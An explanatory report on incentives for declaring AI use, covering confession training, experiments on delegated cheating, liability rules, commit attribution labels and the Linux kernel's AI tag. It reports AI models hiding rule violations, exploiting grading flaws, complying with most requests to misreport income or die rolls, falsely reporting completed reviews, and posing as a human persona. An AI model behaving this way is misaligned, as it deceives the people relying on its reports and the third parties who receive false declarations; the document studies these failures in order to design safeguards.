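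OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks likely to lead it to break rules, invent facts or exploit flaws in the grading. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all attempts. The share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. For example, if it broke instructions in 20 percent of attempts, it would have hidden or missed 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributed most of the missed confessions to the model not recognising that it had done anything wrong. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and confessing to a violation doesn't undo it.

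The method resembles leniency but avoids its main danger, which is that reducing the penalty for those who confess lowers the expected penalty for the offence. Confessing doesn't change the score a model's answer receives. In the earlier factory example, owners who confessed to dumping waste would still face the usual one-in-four chance of a fine, from inspectors who weren't allowed to read the confessions, so confessing wouldn't change the expected fine for dumping.

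The grader still has to distinguish honest reports from false ones. If it accepts 90 percent of true admissions and 30 percent of false denials, the model scores better by admitting its faults. But a grader without evidence of what the model did might accept 95 percent of false denials, in which case the model scores better by denying them. The developer also has to resist lowering the scores of answers that confessions show broke the rules, because that would penalise admissions again.

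Confessions are less useful when the principal or the operator wants to deceive someone. A travel company that tells its agent to call itself Marcus can delete the confession before the customer sees it. That customer needs disclosure on request, as Gausen and colleagues propose. A developer could train the model to give it, and could also add a classifier that recognises questions about identity and corrects false answers. Either measure has to be part of the model service, so that a business using the model can't simply remove it. This is hard to guarantee for a freely downloadable model, because its users can retrain it.

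### What people ask agents to do

People who wouldn't lie on a form themselves may let an agent lie for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how people instruct agents and how the agents respond. In the first, 597 people watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program report for them.

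| How people made the report | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details of the lie to the program, while someone who writes a rule such as "report 6 when the die shows 2" has to spell it out. The 15 percent may exaggerate the difference, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as dishonest, including the one next to full accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

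Delegation therefore seems to reduce L, so an enforcer needs a larger penalty to keep people honest, especially where detection is weak.

Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write such instructions, about a quarter asked for some cheating. Participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the two kinds of agent responded very differently. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent.

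The researchers then tried a task closer to a real declaration. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to report their income, on which they paid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of the income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. The models carried out about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money.

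An employer who wants false forms has to find staff willing to lie, which limits how many the employer can produce. Suppose 20 of 100 principals want a false "no AI" declaration. Human assistants who comply 40 percent of the time would produce eight, and AI agents that comply 95 percent of the time would produce 19.

These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues also found that warnings helped, and that the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. In the tax task, a warning about that specific form of dishonesty had no reliable effect in the system prompt. A journal can't add a ban to an author's instructions to an agent, but it can put an explicit ban on false answers beside the question on its form.

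Principals can also choose an agent that suits them. In another experiment, participants chose between agents after seeing their past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. A developer that trains its model to insist on disclosure may therefore lose customers to a developer that doesn't.

The way a tool asks for instructions can also affect honesty. A principal who tells an agent to "get this paper submitted" is like the participants who set a dial, because the agent is left to decide what to put in the AI box. If the agent has to ask the principal for the answer, a principal who wants to lie has to choose the false answer themselves. In the die-roll experiment, far more people stayed honest when the method required more explicit instructions.

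### Who pays for a lie nobody ordered

Sometimes an agent makes a false declaration that its principal neither wanted nor noticed. The law already deals with employees who cause harm without their employer's knowledge. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal can be responsible in two ways. Under *vicarious liability*, the principal is liable for harm the agent causes while doing its job, sometimes even if the agent departed from its instructions. Under *negligent supervision*, the principal is liable for failing to train or supervise the agent.

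Economists usually justify employer liability on the grounds that employees often can't pay for the harm they cause, while employers can choose, train and supervise them. Both arguments are stronger for an AI agent, which can't pay anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses this reasoning to conclude that it will often be useful to put the incentive on the human principal. It also argues that the law will need the option of holding agents themselves accountable. To do that, the law would have to tell apart agents with stable, coherent goals and attribute actions to each of them.

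To see how the choice of rule affects the principal, suppose an agent makes a false declaration 10 percent of the time if nobody reads its answers. Reading an answer costs the principal 5 euros' worth of time and cuts the error rate to 2 percent. Each false declaration does 200 euros' worth of harm to the people who rely on it. Assume that every false declaration is discovered and that a liable principal pays for the harm in full.

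| When the principal pays | Does the principal read the answers? | Principal's average cost | Harm left with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it knew the answer was false | No | 0 euros | 20 euros |
| Only if it didn't read the answer | Yes | 5 euros | 4 euros |
| Always | Yes | 9 euros | 0 euros |

New York's advertising law resembles the rule in the first row, because an advertiser is liable only if it has actual knowledge. The second and third rules both lead the principal to read the answers. Under the second, an enforcer has to find out whether the principal read them, which is difficult when the only evidence is the principal's own statement. Under the third, the principal also considers the remaining errors when deciding whether to use an agent.

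If the errors come from the model's training, the developer may be able to fix them much more cheaply. Suppose extra training costs 100,000 euros and cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent across a million declarations. That is 10 cents per declaration, compared with 5 euros to read one. A principal that always pays for errors would then face an average cost of 2 euros without reading anything, instead of 9, so it would pay more for the better model. But it can't learn which model is better from a handful of declarations. Independent tests could provide this information. Without them, there is a good case for making the developer pay part of the penalty.

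Better training can make an agent less likely to obey an instruction to lie, but whoever gave the instruction could have prevented the lie simply by not giving it. The principal should therefore pay the penalty if they gave the instruction, and the operator should pay if it put the instruction in the system prompt without telling the principal. An enforcer needs a record of the instructions to determine which of them is liable.

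Strict liability can discourage principals from keeping that record. Suppose a false declaration costs a principal 1,000 euros if somebody finds it. Without logs, 10 percent of its declarations are false and q is 5 percent, so it loses an average of 5 euros per declaration. With logs, it catches some errors itself and only 4 percent are false, but an enforcer who can demand the logs finds 40 percent of them. The average loss rises to 16 euros, so the principal saves money by not keeping logs, even though they reduce its false declarations. If the penalty were three quarters lower for principals that keep complete logs, the average loss with logs would fall to 4 euros, which is less than the loss without them.

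None of this works if nobody can identify the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that questions about third parties depend on what the third party knows about the relationship between principal and agent. If an agent submits a paper from an anonymous account, the editor can do little to whoever sent the agent beyond closing the account.

### Labels that coding tools add by default

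The best evidence on automatic declarations comes from software development. Programmers record each set of changes to a project as a *commit*, with a short message that describes it. Many AI coding agents credit themselves in a line of this message, so the programmer doesn't have to remember to declare that they used one.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to commits by default. The *Settings reference* explains that the line names the model in use when the agent makes the commit. If the software recognises a Claude model but can't confirm the version, the line reads "Claude". Filling in the name from the software avoids the mistake that GPT-5.3-Codex often made when it had to name its maker.

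Users can replace this line with any text or remove it. A company can also use centrally managed settings to keep or remove the line for all its programmers. OpenAI's Codex offers a similar choice. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) shows how a user can set up one profile that credits Codex and another that leaves the credit blank.

Disclosure seems to be more common when the AI tool adds it by default. Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *The AI Attribution Paradox*. Among commits linked to Claude, 80.5 percent explicitly credited it with part of the work, compared with 9.0 percent of those linked to GitHub Copilot. A likely reason is that Claude Code automatically adds a line crediting Claude, though people also use the two tools for different kinds of work. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the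 study can't show how many programmers used AI without mentioning it.

Declaring AI use appears to do these programmers little harm. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23 percent more questions and 21 percent more comments than other commits, but the comments were no more negative. Answering more questions still takes more work, and programmers who expected a hostile reception may have left the credit out.

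Automatic labels can also be wrong. In April 2026, Microsoft changed a default in its code editor, VS Code, to credit Copilot in every commit involving any AI interaction. It's FOSS reports that the change came without a release note. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that programmers then found Copilot credited in commits where they hadn't used it, even after turning off its chat features. Microsoft went back to adding the credit only if the user chooses it.

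This was a false claim of AI use on a large scale, though nobody intended to lie. It also made all the tool's true labels less credible, because a programmer who had used Copilot could now blame the editor for the line. An automatic label has to record what the tool did in that commit, not just that it was installed.

### The Linux kernel's tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ask people to declare AI help themselves. According to Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a contribution made with AI should carry the line "Assisted-by: LLM". Each contribution also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. AI agents must not add this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds and fixes bugs must never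 send anything itself.

The kernel project has solved part of the liability problem by requiring a named person to take responsibility for every contribution. If an agent leaves out the line declaring AI use, the person who signed can't easily blame the agent.

The AI line used to name the model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a change replacing the name with "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer (a person who decides which contributions to accept) was removing the AI lines before adding code to the kernel.

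Christian Brauner, who wrote the change, would have preferred to drop the requirement. In *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026), he argues that apart from the core contributors, most people don't disclose. Vlastimil Babka, another developer, objected that nobody can enforce the rule and that it penalises those who disclose, because a contributor can deny using AI even when the signs are obvious. Laurent Pinchart replied that kernel development relies on trust, so maintainers will demand more from a contributor who deceives them. Stoakes (2026), in *Re: coding-assistants*, agreed with Pinchart and expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to earn it.

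In the terms used here, Babka thinks q is too low for F to matter, while Pinchart thinks F is large. Both can be right about different people. A developer who has sent patches for ten years could lose a valuable reputation, while a newcomer with a new email address has none. If Stoakes's prediction came true, newcomers would have something to lose, but only after spending time earning it.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the LLM attribution line because he already finds it useful for many patches. In a message quoted in *Re: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, he says he can ask contributors to add it if he suspects they used an LLM, and that if they lie, "that's on them". Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a more informative version and showed that an agent can easily learn to list what it did, such as design, code generation or tests.

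### What a log proves

When an AI agent's commit isn't labeled, other programmers can do little to identify it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, removed the lines that identified AI agents, and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. If a project checked the 1 percent of commits that looked most like an agent's work, about a third of them would come from agents, and the check would find only 5 percent of all agent commits. A project with 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, would check ten, find three of the agents' commits and miss the other 56.

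The detectors relied mostly on how the commit was described. Claude Code's typical message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's, so a principal who asks for shorter messages removes much of the evidence. Detectors also did much worse on agents they hadn't seen in training. When trained without any of Claude Code's commits, the best text-based detector did barely better than chance on them.

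*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an accuracy score of 97.2 percent on the easier question of which of five agents wrote a contribution already known to come from one of them. This could help a maintainer who doubts that a contributor named the right agent, but it doesn't distinguish an agent's work from a person's.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why records matter. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a change that affected 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and the maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the commits contained no line disclosing AI use. Nobody could tell from the code who was right, but a log of the session could have shown whether an agent had written whole files or a person had typed them with occasional suggestions.

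A log is more reliable than an agent's statement because software writes it during the work, before anyone knows which answer will be convenient. It can record which model ran, what instructions the principal gave, and which files the agent changed and when. A statement the agent makes afterwards is generated text, and it can differ greatly from the record, as the false reports of completed reviews described earlier did.

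But a log, like a version history, can't rule out AI use on another device. It also can't show that a person understood the code, although it may show that they approved 8,770 lines within a minute of the agent finishing.

The log also has to be hard to change. A principal who keeps it as an ordinary file can delete the awkward parts. A cryptographic signature from the tool would expose later edits, though not a missing log. Horikawa and colleagues recommend storing the attribution in signed commit metadata instead of an optional line of text. They also want the attribution to survive when programmers combine several commits into one, a common operation that can lose the original messages.

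The person making the declaration can't alter a log held by the operator, but the operator has little reason to report its own customers. Claude Code partly solves this by adding a link to the session by default when it works in the cloud. A reader with access can follow the link from the declaration to the record behind it, but the user can turn the link off.

### One patch and five sets of incentives

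Suppose a freelance programmer earns 200 euros if an open-source project accepts her bug fix. She asks an agent to write the fix and its description. The project allows AI but requires contributors to declare it. Maintainers accept 70 percent of fixes without an AI label but only 55 percent of those with one, because they examine labelled fixes more closely. Declaring therefore costs her an average of D = 30 euros.

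Maintainers notice and act on 5 percent of undeclared AI use, and a programmer they catch loses about 300 euros' worth of time to extra checks on her later work. Concealment costs her an average of 16.50 euros, including 1.50 euros in costs other than this penalty, while declaring costs her 30 euros. Concealing therefore saves her money unless her dislike of lying is worth at least 13.50 euros to her. If she didn't mind lying, the penalty would have to rise to 570 euros to make concealment cost as much as declaring.

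The programmer may never face that choice. The agent might not read the project's rule and leave out the label, and she might submit the fix without reading the description. The omission then leaves her 13.50 euros better off on average, and L doesn't apply because she hasn't lied. If she cares only about money, she has no reason to spend time checking.

If the tool credits itself by default, she has to delete the label to hide the AI use, whereas before she only had to leave it out. Suppose leaving out a label would bother her as much as losing 5 euros, but deleting one would bother her as much as losing 20. With q and F unchanged, concealment then costs her 36.50 euros instead of 21.50, so she leaves the label in.

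The operator that sells the coding agent decides whether the label is on by default. Keeping it on advertises the product to everyone who reads the code, although the kernel's developers removed some of that benefit when they replaced model names with "LLM". It may also drive away customers who want a discreet tool. The operator can keep both the advertising and those customers by leaving the label on by default and letting users remove it, as Anthropic does, but then the people most determined to hide their AI use will remove it.

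**The developer** of the model can train it to look for disclosure rules and to refuse to make false statements. When an agent breaks a small project's rule, the developer bears almost none of the harm and has no contract with the project. Its main incentives are to protect its reputation and satisfy its larger customers, some of whom will want to avoid embarrassment.

If the programmer worked for a company instead of freelancing, the company could lock the label for all its staff. A company that sends hundreds of fixes a year has more to lose than one programmer. If a maintainer caught one fix whose AI origin was concealed and put all the company's later contributions under extra scrutiny, F could reach thousands of euros. The company would then have good reason to lock the setting, which would cost almost nothing.

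The maintainers can change the outcome most easily. They can have software reject any submission that doesn't answer the AI question, and quote the rule in the rejection. This resembles the correction that worked best for three of the four agents in Yang, He and Zhou's tests. It also prevents accidental omissions, because a submission can't be accepted until someone has answered. The programmer can still tell the agent to answer "no", but she would then be lying explicitly instead of leaving the question blank.

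How the maintainers treat honest answers matters just as much. If they leave labelled fixes until last and accept only 40 percent of them, D doubles to 60 euros and the penalty needed rises from 570 to 1,140 euros. If they use the label to decide what to check, for example by running more tests on AI-written code, and accept 65 percent, D falls to 10 euros. The existing 300-euro penalty is then more than enough, even though they still catch only one concealed use in 20.
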